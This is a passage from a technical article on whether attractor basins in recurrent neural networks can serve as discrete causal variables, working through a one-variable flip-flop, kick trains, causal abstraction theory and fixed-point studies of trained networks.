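# Attractor basins as discrete causal variables in recurrent networks, and where they fail

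## Recurrent networks, attractors and high-level causal models

A recurrent neural network is an artificial neural network whose units feed back on one another, so its activity at each moment depends on its activity a moment earlier as well as on the current input. This feedback gives the network a memory. Neuroscientists train such networks on laboratory tasks to model how a brain circuit might hold information, and engineers have long used them on text, speech and other sequences. Once a network has learned its task, people usually want a description of how it works that is shorter than the full list of its weights.

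The one-bit flip-flop is about the simplest task on which to look for a discrete causal variable in a recurrent network. The network receives brief positive or negative pulses, separated by silences of varying length, and its output must keep the sign of the last pulse until the next one arrives. Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, trained a network of 1,000 units on a version with pulses of ±1 and target outputs of ±0.5. Their training loss ignores the output during each pulse and for a short while after it, so it scores only the output during the rest of the silence. To do the task, the network has to store one bit in the activity of its 1,000 units.

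### States, fixed points and basins

Take the activities of all the units at one moment and call that list the network's state, h. The state space is the space of all possible activity patterns; for 1,000 units it has 1,000 dimensions, and each state is a single point in it. In discrete time the network follows a recurrent update, h(t+1) = F(h(t), u(t)), where u is the input. The continuous-time version that Ger and Barak use is

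dh/dt = −h + (1/√N) W φ(h) + m u(t)

Here N is the number of units, W is the matrix of connection weights, φ is a function applied to each unit separately (typically flattening out for large values), and m is the vector of input weights. The first term makes activity decay, the second lets the recurrent connections replenish it, and the third pushes the state in the direction m whenever a pulse arrives. The state's path through state space is called its trajectory.

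Now hold the input constant, usually at zero. A state that the dynamics leave unchanged is a fixed point: F(h\*, u) = h\*, or in continuous time dh/dt = 0. Whether a network can rest there in practice depends on what becomes of a small displacement δ. To first order δ obeys dδ/dt = Jδ, where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of partial derivatives of the dynamics at h\*. For the equation above, J = −I + (1/√N) W D, with I the identity matrix and D a diagonal matrix of the slopes of φ at the fixed point. The eigenvalues of J give the rates at which displacements grow or shrink along its characteristic directions. If every eigenvalue has a negative real part, all small displacements die out and the fixed point is stable. A single positive real part makes it unstable, and a fixed point that attracts along some directions and repels along others is a saddle. (In discrete time the dividing line is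 an eigenvalue of magnitude 1. Exactly on the line, in either case, the linear test decides nothing.)

*Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012) made fixed-point analysis a standard way to study trained networks, using a three-bit flip-flop as one example. The procedure searches numerically for states that minimise q(h) = ½‖F(h, u) − h‖², half the squared distance the state moves in one step, and then computes the Jacobian at each minimum where q is effectively zero. *FixedPointFinder* (Golub, 2018) packages the search as an open-source tool. A survey, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), lists flip-flops, sine-wave generators and context-dependent decision tasks among its applications.

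Khona and Fiete (2022), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, define an attractor as a minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. The simplest kind is a stable fixed point; others include closed loops around which the state circulates forever, and chaotic sets. Where several attractors coexist, the starting state determines which one the system reaches, and the set of all starting states that converge to a given attractor is its basin. *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning* (2021) defines the basin of a fixed point x\* under input u as the set of states x for which fⁿ(x, u), the update f applied n times, tends to x\* as n goes to infinity. It counts a fixed point as an attractor if its basin contains more than the point itself. This criterion is slightly too broad because saddles also meet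 it, since states lying exactly along a saddle's attracting directions converge to it. Khona and Fiete's definition excludes saddles by requiring all nearby states to converge.

The qualifier "under input u" is needed because fixed points and basins are defined for the dynamics at one particular input. When the input changes, they can move, merge or vanish, and a pulse can rewrite the memory only because of these changes.

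### A flip-flop with one variable

All of this fits in a single equation:

dx/dt = x − x³ + u(t)

With no input, the right-hand side is zero at x = −1, 0 and +1. In one dimension the Jacobian is the slope, 1 − 3x², which equals −2 at x = ±1 and +1 at x = 0, so −1 and +1 are stable and 0 is unstable. Negative starting values converge to −1 and positive ones to +1. A system that starts exactly at 0 stays there and is in neither basin.

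Without input, dx/dt is minus the slope of the potential V(x) = −x²/2 + x⁴/4. This potential has two valleys of depth ¼, with floors at x = −1 and x = +1, separated by a hump that peaks at x = 0. The state moves downhill without momentum, so it cannot overshoot a valley floor and climb the other side. Fischer and Lackner (2016), in *About Learning in Recurrent Bistable Gradient Networks*, describe networks in which every neuron has this potential and the other neurons contribute a term that shifts the curve x − x³ up or down. If the shift is large enough, only one of the stable points remains.

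To push the state out of its valley, an input must be stronger than about 0.385 (exactly 2/(3√3)), the size of x − x³ at its two turning points. A weaker input leaves the state in its valley however long it lasts. A pulse of +1 is well above the threshold. While it is on, the only fixed point is at x ≈ 1.32, and the state moves towards it from anywhere. Starting at −1, the state takes about 1.36 units of time to reach 0. If the pulse ends sooner, the state returns to −1; if it ends later, the state settles at +1 and the bit has flipped.

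In one dimension, the unstable point has no attracting direction, so it is not a saddle. Adding a second variable that decays, dy/dt = −y, turns the point into a saddle at (0, 0). It attracts along y and repels along x, and the line x = 0 is the boundary between the two basins.

It is fair to wonder whether a single variable can stand in for a network of a thousand units. For Ger and Barak's flip-flop it very nearly can. Their recurrent weights have rank one, meaning that all the feedback runs along a single direction in state space. In the limit of many units, and as long as the weights stay close to a Gaussian distribution during training, the activity κ along that direction obeys, once the input has died away,

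dκ/dt = −κ + σκ / √(1 + (π/2) s²κ²)

where σ measures how strongly activity along the direction feeds back on itself and s² is the mean squared weight along it. When σ is below 1, everything decays to zero. When σ is above 1, zero becomes unstable and two stable points appear, one on each side; close to zero the equation reduces to a linear term minus a cubic one, which is the toy system again up to a change of scale. *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (2020) proves a discrete-time counterpart for a one-unit cell: above a feedback strength of 1, and with zero input, the negative numbers are one basin and the positive numbers the other.

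The reduction does not depend on rank-one weights. In *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025) took a 100-unit network trained on a decision task and fitted a fifth-order polynomial in one variable to its dynamics while the sensory input was on. The fitted equation has two stable points, one for each choice, and an unstable point that separates their basins. The stimulus affects the choice by moving the unstable point. At one stimulus value, the input directly pushes the network toward the wrong choice, but the network still reaches the correct one because it starts in that choice's basin.

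### Causal models and abstraction

Knowing which basin a network is in lets us predict where it will go if nobody interferes, but a causal model must predict the effects of interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, and a mechanism for each variable that computes its value from the values of the others. The basic intervention fixes a variable by replacing its mechanism with a constant and leaves the downstream mechanisms unchanged.

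We can turn the toy flip-flop into a causal model by dividing time into slots, each with room for one pulse and a long silence after it. The low-level model L has two variables per slot, the input uₖ and the state xₖ at the end of the slot. The mechanism for xₖ runs the differential equation through slot k, starting from xₖ₋₁. A much simpler model H has a pulse variable Pₖ with values −1, 0 and +1, a memory Mₖ with values −1 and +1, and an output equal to Mₖ. The mechanism for the memory sets Mₖ = Pₖ if Pₖ is not zero, and Mₖ = Mₖ₋₁ otherwise.

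H is plainly a good summary of what the flip-flop is supposed to do. Whether it is also a correct account of what goes on inside L is a further question, and answering it takes an abstraction map τ, which, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) puts it, translates the states of a network into the states of an algorithm. Here τ sends xₖ to its sign. A second map, ω, translates interventions: forcing xₖ to −0.9 in L corresponds to forcing Mₖ to −1 in H. H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

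τ(result of running L under i) = result of running H under ω(i)

Intervening and then abstracting must give the same result as abstracting and then intervening. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) describes how, in practice, researchers sample interventions and measure how often the two results agree. This leads to graded, approximate versions of the condition.

Geiger and colleagues show that any abstraction which assigns separate groups of low-level variables to the high-level ones breaks down into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. Replacing x by its sign merges values. One of their examples comes close to labelling states by basin. They model bubble sort, which repeatedly passes over a list and swaps neighbours that are out of order, as an infinite series of partly sorted lists, and then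 replace each series by the value on which it eventually settles. Their maps may also be partial, so τ can leave some low-level states without a high-level value, as is necessary at x = 0 in the toy system.

The definition is substantive because it includes a demand about interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, recall that early accounts of physical computation asked only for some mapping under which the system's transitions match the program's. "Triviality arguments" persuaded many philosophers that this criterion was too weak. Anyone can divide a network's state space into regions and name them, but the names explain something once they predict what the network does after someone changes its state.

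### An interchange intervention, step by step

One way to move the network's state is an interchange intervention, which runs the network on a base input but replaces part of its internal state with the value that part takes on a different, source input.

1. Start the toy system at +1 and give it the source input: a pulse of −1 lasting two time units, then silence. The state crosses zero, reaches about −0.8 by the end of the pulse and settles at −1. Record it.
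2. Start again at +1 with the base input, a pulse of +1 and then silence. The state ends the slot at +1.
3. At that moment overwrite the state with the recorded −1, and let the base run continue through a second slot without a pulse. The output is −1, where the undisturbed base run would have given +1.
4. Do the same in H. The source run gives M₁ = −1; set M₁ to −1 in the base run, and the output in the second slot is −1.

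The two models agree. They also agree if the second slot of the base input contains a +1 pulse lasting two time units, in which case both end at +1 despite the swap.

This is a weak test, though, because a recurrent network's future depends on its past only through its present state. Copying the whole state makes the rest of the run continue the source run, whichever high-level model is right. A partial swap is a more demanding test. In the two-variable toy, replacing x alone changes the output and replacing y alone does not, as expected if the memory lies in x. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) uses partial swaps on networks that memorise sequences of symbols. The experimenters start with a random target sequence and select each position with probability one half. The base is a copy of the target with random symbols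 at the selected positions, and the source is a copy with random symbols everywhere else. If the representations of the selected positions are separate parts of the state, moving them from source to base should make the network produce the target, which neither input contained.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied the method both to an LSTM, a recurrent architecture with gates that control what it keeps, and to BERT, a non-recurrent transformer. For each network, it looked for the largest subset of examples on which a hand-written logical model was an abstraction of the network. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the same criterion in its scoring. An interchange intervention can only write in values that the network reaches on some input, which is an important limitation for basins. A well-trained flip-flop spends most of its time near −1 or +1,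 so swaps made during the silences will rarely put it near 0.

### The basin label as a high-level variable

The proposal generalises the sign of x to networks with several attractors. Its high-level variable is the basin label, which names the attractor that the current state would reach if the input stayed at its resting value. A version of this idea is already common. For instance, *Random matrix theory of sparse neuronal networks with heterogeneous timescales* (2025) describes networks that store a binary sequence by moving between attractors. Each incoming bit drives the state from one basin into another, so the attractor the system occupies encodes the inputs so far. The basin label also gives a value to states that have not yet reached an attractor.

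Treating attractor basins as states would replace a thousand activations with a state machine that a person can read. The machine has two states for a one-bit flip-flop and four for a two-bit one. *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* (2018) represents a trained two-bit network as a directed graph, with stable fixed points as the nodes and the trajectories between them as the edges. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) extracts a machine without looking at attractors. It treats the activation vector after each input sequence as a state and follows where the next symbol sends it. If enough of these vectors coincide, every transition leads to a state already on the list, and the result is a finite automaton whose outputs match the network's. Settling into an attractor can make vectors coincide, because it erases the differences between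 states that started in the same basin. If a machine were built on basins, the network's dynamics would therefore explain why it has the states it has. Such a machine would also make predictions about states that no input produces, such as an activity pattern set by hand, provided that states in the same basin respond alike to the next pulse.

However, basin labels are discrete, while the network's state changes continuously. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) describes the same mismatch between recurrent networks, which follow continuous trajectories, and statistical models that jump between a few hidden states. Using basins as discrete variables raises several problems. A tiny push can change the label of a state near a boundary. Slow points and ghosts (the remnants of stable points that have vanished) can hold a trajectory for a long time where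 there is no attractor. Some trajectories settle late or never. Real networks also run for a finite time and often with noise, whereas the definition of a basin assumes unlimited time and no noise.

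## When basin membership works as a discrete causal variable

Hold a network's input at its resting value, usually zero, and write φₜ(x) for the state the network reaches t time units after leaving state x. If the network has attractors A₁ to Aₙ, its basin label is

B(x) = i, if φₜ(x) converges to Aᵢ as t → ∞

In a simulation, researchers can find a state's label by copying the state, switching off the input and running the copy until it settles. States exactly on a basin boundary converge to no attractor, so they have no label. *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* (2026) uses the same convergence test to define ecological basins. It also covers the limiting case in which one equilibrium attracts every starting state, so B would have a single value and carry no information.

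The basin label B(x) stays the same as long as nothing disturbs the network. Running the network for s time units and then for t more is the same as running it for s + t, so φₜ(φₛ(x)) = φₛ₊ₜ(x). The trajectories from x and φₛ(x) therefore have the same limit as t grows, so B(φₛ(x)) = B(x). In a high-level model, this becomes the rule "keep the value", which applies to the flip-flop's memory in a slot without a pulse.

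This half of the rule follows from the definition. It holds for any system with several attractors, including systems not trained to remember anything, so a label that persists without input is no evidence that the network uses it. That evidence has to come from how the network responds to inputs and interventions.

### Nearest attractor, cluster and output

In the toy flip-flop, dx/dt = x − x³, the sign of x gives the basin, the nearest attractor and the output, but only because the system is symmetric.

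*Quantifying resilience to recurrent ecosystem disturbances using flow-kick dynamics* (Meyer, Hoyer-Leitzel and colleagues, 2018) models a fish population that grows to 100 kilotonnes if it starts above 20 and dies out if it starts below. A stock of 30 grows to 100 even though it is much closer to 0, so assigning each state to its nearest attractor would misclassify it.

Clusters of recorded activity are no safer, because they depend on where the network spends its time and when the experimenter samples it. Suppose regular kicks move the toy system from −0.95 to −0.15, and it recovers after each one (a case worked out below). A clustering algorithm given the states just before and just after each kick would find two groups, although every state lies in the basin of −1. Given different data, the same algorithm might group −0.15 with +0.15, even though they are in different basins.

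The current output can also disagree with the basin label. Meyer and colleagues describe this in Stommel's model of ocean circulation, which has two attractors with opposite directions of flow. In some states in the basin of today's circulation, the water temporarily flows the other way. Ger and Barak's training loss allows the same mismatch in a flip-flop, because it ignores the output during each pulse and briefly afterwards.

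### The condition for an update rule

For B to work as a variable in a causal model, its next value must depend only on its present value and the input: B(next) = g(B, input). Write Φᵤ(x) for the state after input u has come and gone. A rule g exists if, for every input u and every pair of visited states x and x′,

B(x) = B(x′) implies B(Φᵤ(x)) = B(Φᵤ(x′))

An input must send all visited states in a basin to the same basin, which need not be the one they started in.

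This is a special case of a general requirement on abstractions, which Xia and Bareinboim (2025) call the abstract invariance condition in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*. Two low-level values may share a high-level value only if their downstream effects agree at the high level. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, similarly warn against replacing three variables with their sum when settings with equal sums lead to different outcomes.

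The rule can hold only for visited states, meaning those the network is actually in when a kick arrives. An instantaneous kick of +k moves every state between −k and 0 across the boundary but leaves every state to the left of −k in the basin of −1, so any positive kick, however small, breaks the rule over the whole basin.

With kicks of ±1.5, the label always takes the sign of the latest kick, provided that the state is between −1.5 and 1.5 when the first kick arrives and the gaps between kicks are at least 0.24 time units. A kick towards the other side carries the state past zero. A kick away from zero leaves it below 3 in absolute value, and it returns to within 1.5 in at most 0.24 time units, so the state is also between −1.5 and 1.5 when each later kick arrives. The rule is exact even though the state may be far from any attractor when a kick arrives.

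An experimenter who sets a network's state directly can put it in a state that it never reaches in ordinary runs. A rule that holds in every ordinary run may therefore fail as soon as the experimenter intervenes.

### Two kicks, and a train of kicks

A smaller instantaneous kick of +0.8 moves the toy system from rest at −1 to −0.2, where it keeps its label and starts to drift back. A second kick of +0.8 will flip the label if the state is still to the right of −0.8 when the kick arrives.

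The equation has an exact solution that gives the timing. Let w = x²/(1 − x²). Since dx/dt = x(1 − x²),

dw/dt = [2x/(1 − x²)²] · x(1 − x²) = 2x²/(1 − x²) = 2w

and w grows as e^(2t). At −0.2, w is 0.04/0.96, or 1/24. At −0.8 it is 0.64/0.36, or 16/9, which is 42.7 times as large. The recovery from −0.2 to −0.8 therefore takes ½ ln 42.7 ≈ 1.88 time units.

A second kick after 1.8 time units moves the state from −0.777 to +0.023, and the run ends at +1. A kick of the same size after 2.0 time units moves the state from −0.833 to −0.033, and the run ends at −1. The label was −1 before the second kick in both runs.

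Surviving the second kick does not settle the matter, because the state now starts its recovery from closer to the boundary than before. In an endless train of evenly spaced kicks, the label survives only if there is somewhere in the basin where the state can regain 0.8 between one kick and the next. Let a be its distance from zero just after a kick. The time it needs to travel from −a to −(a + 0.8) is

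T(a) = ½ ln { (a + 0.8)² (1 − a²) / [ a² (1 − (a + 0.8)²) ] }

The time T(a) is long when a is close to 0, because the state leaves the boundary slowly, and when a is close to 0.2, because it approaches −1 slowly. It is shortest when the starting and final speeds are equal, that is, when a − a³ = (a + 0.8) − (a + 0.8)³. This reduces to a² + 0.8a − 0.12 = 0, so a ≈ 0.129 and T(0.129) ≈ 2.96.

With shorter gaps, the state loses ground at every kick until it crosses. With longer gaps, a run that starts at −1 settles into a cycle inside its basin. Stepping the exact solution forward gives the same threshold:

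| Gap between kicks | Kick that flips the label |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2nd |
| 2.0 | 3rd |
| 2.5 | 4th |
| 2.9 | 11th |
| 3.0 | none (the state cycles between −0.95 and −0.15) |

Position within a basin thus carries causal information that the label omits. Adding the time since the last kick to the high-level model would fix the two-kick case but not the train of kicks. When the kicks are 2.5 time units apart, the third does not change the label but the fourth flips it, even though the time since the last kick is the same for both.

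Meyer and colleagues study the same structure, which they call a flow-kick system. They prove that the critical gap is the shortest time in which the system can recover from one kick, taken over all positions between the attractor and the boundary. The proof covers any one-variable system whose recovery speed has a single peak between those two points, including the toy system. They also find that repeated kicks create a new threshold inside the old basin. If fishers take 12 kilotonnes every three months, their model population holds steady between about 73 and 85, but it collapses if it starts below 54. Without fishing, it would recover from any level above 20. The toy system behaves the same way. When kicks are 3 time units apart, a state that lands to the right of about −0.106 after a kick may still be in the basin of −1, but later kicks will push it out.

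In a system with one variable, a longer rest between kicks is always at least as safe as a shorter one, but this may not hold with two variables. Meyer and colleagues apply repeated, equal pulses of fresh water to the ocean model. When the pulses are 0.1 time units apart, the system temporarily enters the other basin but ends up staying in its original one. When they are one time unit apart, it escapes permanently. The undisturbed path back to the attractor first leads away from it, and a longer rest gives the state time to follow this detour to a point where the next pulse is more disruptive. Such detours could also occur in a network of a thousand units, so we can't assume that a memory becomes steadily safer as a silence goes on.

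### Inputs that last

Unlike a kick, which moves the state across a fixed landscape, a sustained input changes the landscape. With a constant input of 0.3, the toy system's stable points move to −0.79 and 1.13, and the unstable point between them moves from 0 to −0.34. States with the same zero-input label can again respond differently to the same input. A state at −0.2 when the input comes on has the label −1, but it is now above the boundary and heads for 1.13. It crosses zero after about 1.08 time units, and if the input ends after that, its label has flipped. A state that starts at −1 settles at −0.79 and returns to −1 when the input ends, however long the input lasts.

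As the input grows, the left stable point and the unstable point approach each other. They meet at about −0.577 when u reaches the threshold of about 0.385, and above that threshold there is no left basin. The zero-input label still gives the attractor that the state would reach if the input stopped at that moment, but it no longer describes where the state is going. During a +1 pulse, a state that starts at −1 keeps the label −1 until it crosses zero, although it moves toward the positive side from the start.

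One response is to use the basins for the current input. The label can then change even though the state has not moved, as it does for the state at −0.2 when the input of 0.3 comes on. The other is to read the zero-input label only after the input has ended, which is why the high-level flip-flop model divides time into slots that each end with a period of no input.

The update rule then holds from slot to slot only if the pulse lasts long enough. In the basin of −1, a +1 pulse lasting one time unit flips states to the right of about −0.72 but not those further left. A pulse of two time units moves the whole basin into the basin of +1, because even a state that starts arbitrarily far to the left reaches zero within about 1.92 time units. The swap experiment in the previous section used two-unit pulses.

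Repeated kicks approach a constant input as they become smaller and more frequent. Kicks of 0.8 must be at least 2.96 time units apart to leave the basin label unchanged, which limits the average push to 0.27 per time unit. Kicks of 0.5 need gaps of only 1.44, which raises the limit to 0.35. As the kicks shrink further, the limit rises towards 0.385, the strength at which a constant input removes the left stable point. Meyer and colleagues derive the same limit for their systems in general. In their fishery example, harvesting 12 kilotonnes every three months and harvesting 40 every ten months both remove 48 kilotonnes a year, but only the second causes a collapse.

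### What "set B to 1" can mean

Setting B to +1 is a single action in the high-level model, but in the toy system it could mean setting the state to any positive number. An experimenter might place the state on the attractor, copy in a value from another run, or nudge the state just past the boundary.

If no further input arrives, the choice makes no difference, because every version ends at +1. But if a kick of −0.8 follows immediately, a state at +1 lands at 0.2 and keeps its label, while a state at 0.1 lands at −0.7 and loses it. Waiting slowly removes the ambiguity. The state at 0.1 needs 2.59 time units to get beyond 0.8, and starting ten times closer to zero adds about 2.3 more. The ambiguity matters only if the next input arrives while the difference in position still affects the outcome.

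*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) describes experiments that put patients on diets to change their total cholesterol. Some found that raising it increased heart disease, and others found that raising it reduced heart disease. Total cholesterol includes LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it, so "raise total cholesterol" stood for two interventions with opposite effects.

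Xia and Bareinboim propose a way to keep such a variable anyway. They treat the high-level intervention as a probability distribution over the low-level ones it might stand for. In their example, two insurance plans both count as "cheap", but insurers accept 90% of the claims under one and 10% under the other. One company mostly sells the better cheap plan, and another mostly sells the worse one. If each company keeps its usual mix, then by the paper's figures a cheap plan leads to acceptance 74% of the time at the first company and 26% at the second, so the effect of "cheap" depends on which company sells the plan.

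The basin label can become probabilistic in the same way. If the second of two +0.8 kicks comes after 1 or 3 time units with equal chance, a model given only labels and kicks can correctly predict that the label flips half the time. But the distribution depends on the schedule of kicks, so a new schedule needs a new distribution.

Interventions on part of the state raise a further difficulty. Consider two units that excite each other:

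dx/dt = −x + tanh(2y)
dy/dt = −y + tanh(2x)

This network has stable points where both units are at +0.96 or both at −0.96, and a saddle at (0, 0). By symmetry, the boundary between the basins is the line x + y = 0, so the basin label is the sign of x + y. Setting x to 0.2 does not determine the label, because the label also depends on y.

Beckers and Halpern give a rule for translating such partial settings. A low-level setting counts as a given high-level one if the states compatible with the first map exactly onto the values compatible with the second. Fixing x alone leaves both labels possible, so under this rule it translates to no intervention, even though setting x to 2 when both units are at −0.96 flips the label. Beckers and Halpern meet the same problem in a model where an object's mass, height and velocity determine its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing the mass alone affects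 the energies but leaves every pair of energies possible. They solve the problem by allowing only interventions that set all three quantities together. The corresponding restriction for the two-unit network is to allow only interventions that set both units at once.

Whether setting a unit to a given value rewrites the memory also depends on how long the unit is held there. If both units again start at −0.96 and the experimenter sets x to 0.2 for an instant, the sum is −0.76 and the network returns to where it was. If the experimenter holds x at 0.2, the other unit rises towards 0.38 and the sum passes zero after about 0.84 time units. If the experimenter lets go after that, the network settles at +0.96.

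Philosophers and statisticians have found this distinction in other systems. Weinberger (2023), as summarised in *Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects* (2026), pointed out that clamping a variable can lead to a different equilibrium, with a different causal ordering, than letting the variable reach equilibrium by itself.

Janzing, Rubenstein and Schölkopf (2018), in *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series*, quantify a related mismatch. In their model, a fluctuating quantity X drives Y, and both partly carry over from one time step to the next. Suppose half of each carries over, and each unit of X adds one unit to Y a step later. Observing X one unit higher at a single moment then predicts that Y is 0.67 higher at that moment, while holding X one unit higher permanently raises the average of Y by 2. No single equation from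 X to Y fits both figures. They resolve this by replacing X with a weighted average of its own past, choosing the weights so that nothing else about X's history matters for Y. "Set the average to 3" is then unambiguous for the same reason that "set B to 1" is when all the states it might stand for respond alike.

### Causal models of equilibria

B refers to where a network ends up, so the natural theory to use is the one that builds causal models from equilibria. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2013) shows how to do this for systems of differential equations. The method finds the mechanism of one variable by clamping all the others at fixed values for all time, letting the remaining one settle, and recording where it settles as a function of the clamped values. The paper's main example is a row of masses joined by springs,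 with friction. Each mass comes to rest at a position that depends on the positions of its two neighbours, and the resulting equations correctly predict where the free masses will settle if someone pins the others.

The construction requires a unique equilibrium that the system reaches from every starting state, with or without the clamps. A network with memory violates this requirement by design. Mooij and colleagues remark that one could require convergence to a single equilibrium from only some starting states. *Learning soft interventions in complex equilibrium systems* (2021) similarly confines its theory to the neighbourhood of one equilibrium. For the toy flip-flop, this would mean keeping only the negative starting states, which all end at −1. The model would be valid, but B would be constant, so the model would no longer represent the memory.

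Rubenstein and colleagues define "exact transformations", which meet the condition for causal abstraction given in the previous section and also require the map ω on interventions to respect the order in which one can add further interventions to earlier ones. In one of their examples, the detailed model is a time series and the abstraction map τ sends each trajectory to its limit. The basin label is very similar, since it sends a state to the attractor at the end of its trajectory. But their theorem assumes linear dynamics that form a contraction, meaning that each step brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed proportion. A contraction can have only one stable point, because two would have to stay where they are while also moving closer together, so the theorem covers only systems that end up at the same point wherever they start.

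Bongers and Mooij (2018), in *From Random Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, call the assumption of a single equilibrium "rather strong" and drop it. Every equilibrium that the system can reach is then a solution of the causal model's equations, which may have several solutions. For the toy flip-flop, the equation is x = x + (x − x³), with solutions −1, 0 and +1. The model treats the unstable point, 0, the same way as the other two, and nothing in it selects one of the three.

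Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018) prove in *Beyond Structural Causal Models* that adding the starting state to the model as an extra cause does not always work. Their example is a chemical reaction in which an enzyme binds a substrate to form a complex, which then releases a product. The total amount of enzyme, free and bound, never changes, so the equilibrium depends on how much there was at the start. If any three of the four concentrations are held constant, the fourth settles at a value that does not depend on the starting amounts, and this determines its structural equation. Doing this for each concentration gives four equations, none of which contains the starting amounts. Because the equilibrium does depend on those amounts, the four equations cannot determine it, so no structural causal model over these four equilibrium concentrations is complete.

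The same argument applies to the two-unit network. If y is clamped, x settles at tanh(2y) wherever it started, and if x is clamped, y settles at tanh(2x). Those are the only structural equations consistent with the clamps, and without a clamp they have three joint solutions. The starting state determines which solution the network reaches, but neither equation includes it. The network's memory of its starting state depends on the loop between the units, and clamping either unit breaks that loop.

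Blom and colleagues replace structural equations with causal constraints. Each constraint comes with a list of the interventions under which it holds, so it can hold in the undisturbed system but fail when someone clamps one of its variables. For the enzyme, they add the conservation of total enzyme, which holds unless someone intervenes on the free enzyme or the complex. The two-unit network needs an added constraint that the sign of x + y at equilibrium equals its sign at the start, which holds as long as nobody clamps either unit. With that constraint, the model has exactly one solution in every case.

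They also prove that a model of this kind exists for any dynamical system whose equations have a unique solution from each starting state, with or without clamps. The proof is of limited help because it adds a separate constraint for each set of clamped variables, which in effect requires the equilibrium to be whatever the dynamics lead to from the given start. For a network of 1,000 units, this just restates the simulation. Writing a short constraint like the one for two units requires already knowing the basins.

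A causal model of a multistable network that contains only final equilibria and permanent clamps cannot represent the network's memory. The slotted flip-flop model represents the memory with a separate variable at each step and includes the previous label as an explicit cause: Mₖ = g(Mₖ₋₁, Pₖ). No variable depends on itself, so the equations always have exactly one solution, and an intervention sets the label at one moment while leaving later pulses free to change it. But the model requires the update condition to hold at every slot. Strong pulses can ensure this by overriding differences in position within a basin, and long gaps between pulses can do so by letting those differences fade. In the toy system, kicks of 0.8 are too weak and gaps of 2.5 are too short, and the model is right for three slots and wrong at the fourth.

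## What trained networks and brain recordings show

The toy flip-flop has two basins because its equation was chosen to produce them. Training a network on a memory task only rewards correct outputs, so researchers have to check afterwards whether the network stores its memories in basins. Sussillo and Barak did this for a three-bit flip-flop, and most of the later work on artificial networks uses their method.

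### Twenty-six fixed points

Their network had 1,000 randomly connected units, three inputs and three outputs. Each output had to hold the sign of the last pulse on its own input and ignore the other two inputs, so the network needed 2³ = 8 memories. They did not specify attractors in training, and the FORCE rule they used changed only the output weights. Because the outputs fed back into the network, this also changed its recurrent dynamics, but only by adding a rank-three matrix to the random connections.

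Stable fixed points are easy to find by running the network until it stops. Saddles are harder to find because nearby trajectories generally leave them whether time runs forwards or backwards. Minimising q, which in continuous time is half the squared speed, ½|dx/dt|², avoids this problem. At a small displacement δ from a fixed point, the velocity is roughly Jδ, where J is the Jacobian at that point, so q is roughly ½|Jδ|². This is positive in every direction that J does not map to zero, so a saddle is a local minimum of q even though the dynamics push the state away from it.

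Sussillo and Barak illustrate the search with two equations:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂
dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

This system has attractors at (1, ½) and (−1, −½) and a saddle at (0, 0), where the eigenvalues of J are about 0.37 and −1.37. A state that starts near the origin almost always drifts to one of the attractors, but a search that decreases q from the same place ends at the origin.

Sussillo and Barak drove the flip-flop network through its transitions between memories, picked 600 states at random from those trajectories, and searched for a fixed point from each one with the input off. The searches found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each memory. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction, and trajectories started just off them ran to the memories on either side. The other two had four unstable directions each. Their outgoing trajectories seemed to connect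 three memories, and Sussillo and Barak saw no obvious use for these two points.

Three separate copies of the toy flip-flop would have 3³ = 27 fixed points: 8 stable, 12 with one unstable direction, 6 with two and 1 with three. The trained network therefore has the expected memories but not the expected boundaries between them. Only 12 pairs of memories differ by one bit, and some pairs have more than one saddle between them. The count of 26 covers points near the network's usual paths, because every search began on one of those paths.

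### Turning up the pulse

Sussillo and Barak tested whether a saddle governs a switch by raising the pulse amplitude in small steps from 0 to 1 for a single transition, from memory (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1). With larger pulses, the trajectories passed closer and closer to one of the saddles before returning to the starting memory, until eventually the network switched.

The toy flip-flop behaves the same way. Starting from a state of −1, the threshold amplitude for a pulse lasting two time units is about 0.774. A pulse of amplitude 0.77 leaves the state at about −0.01, and the state then takes 3.8 time units just to return to −0.5.

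The experimenter varies only the pulse's amplitude, so the sweep establishes that amplitude determines which memory the network ends up in. The near misses are weaker evidence than they seem. If the state stays in one basin without a pulse and ends up in another with a full pulse, some amplitude in between must leave it in neither, and a trajectory that starts close to the boundary must follow it for a while. The sweep also identifies the saddle, because the trajectories approached a point that the search had already found without using any of the intermediate pulses.

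The test also covers only one transition out of 24, starting from rest. It doesn't show whether other states in the same basin would respond the same way to the same pulse, as they must for a basin label to have an update rule. Each sweep crosses the boundary at only one place, so mapping the whole boundary requires other methods.

### Does every network find the same solution?

A result from one network trained with one algorithm might not hold for others. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on the three-bit task. They used four architectures (a plain recurrent network and three with gates, including the LSTM and the GRU), two activation functions, three sizes from 64 to 256 units and four strengths of regularisation, with 30 random seeds for each combination.

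The first of two comparisons measured how well a linear transformation could align the activity of two networks given the same inputs. By this measure, the networks fell into groups by architecture and activation function, so the geometry of their activity depended heavily on choices unrelated to the task.

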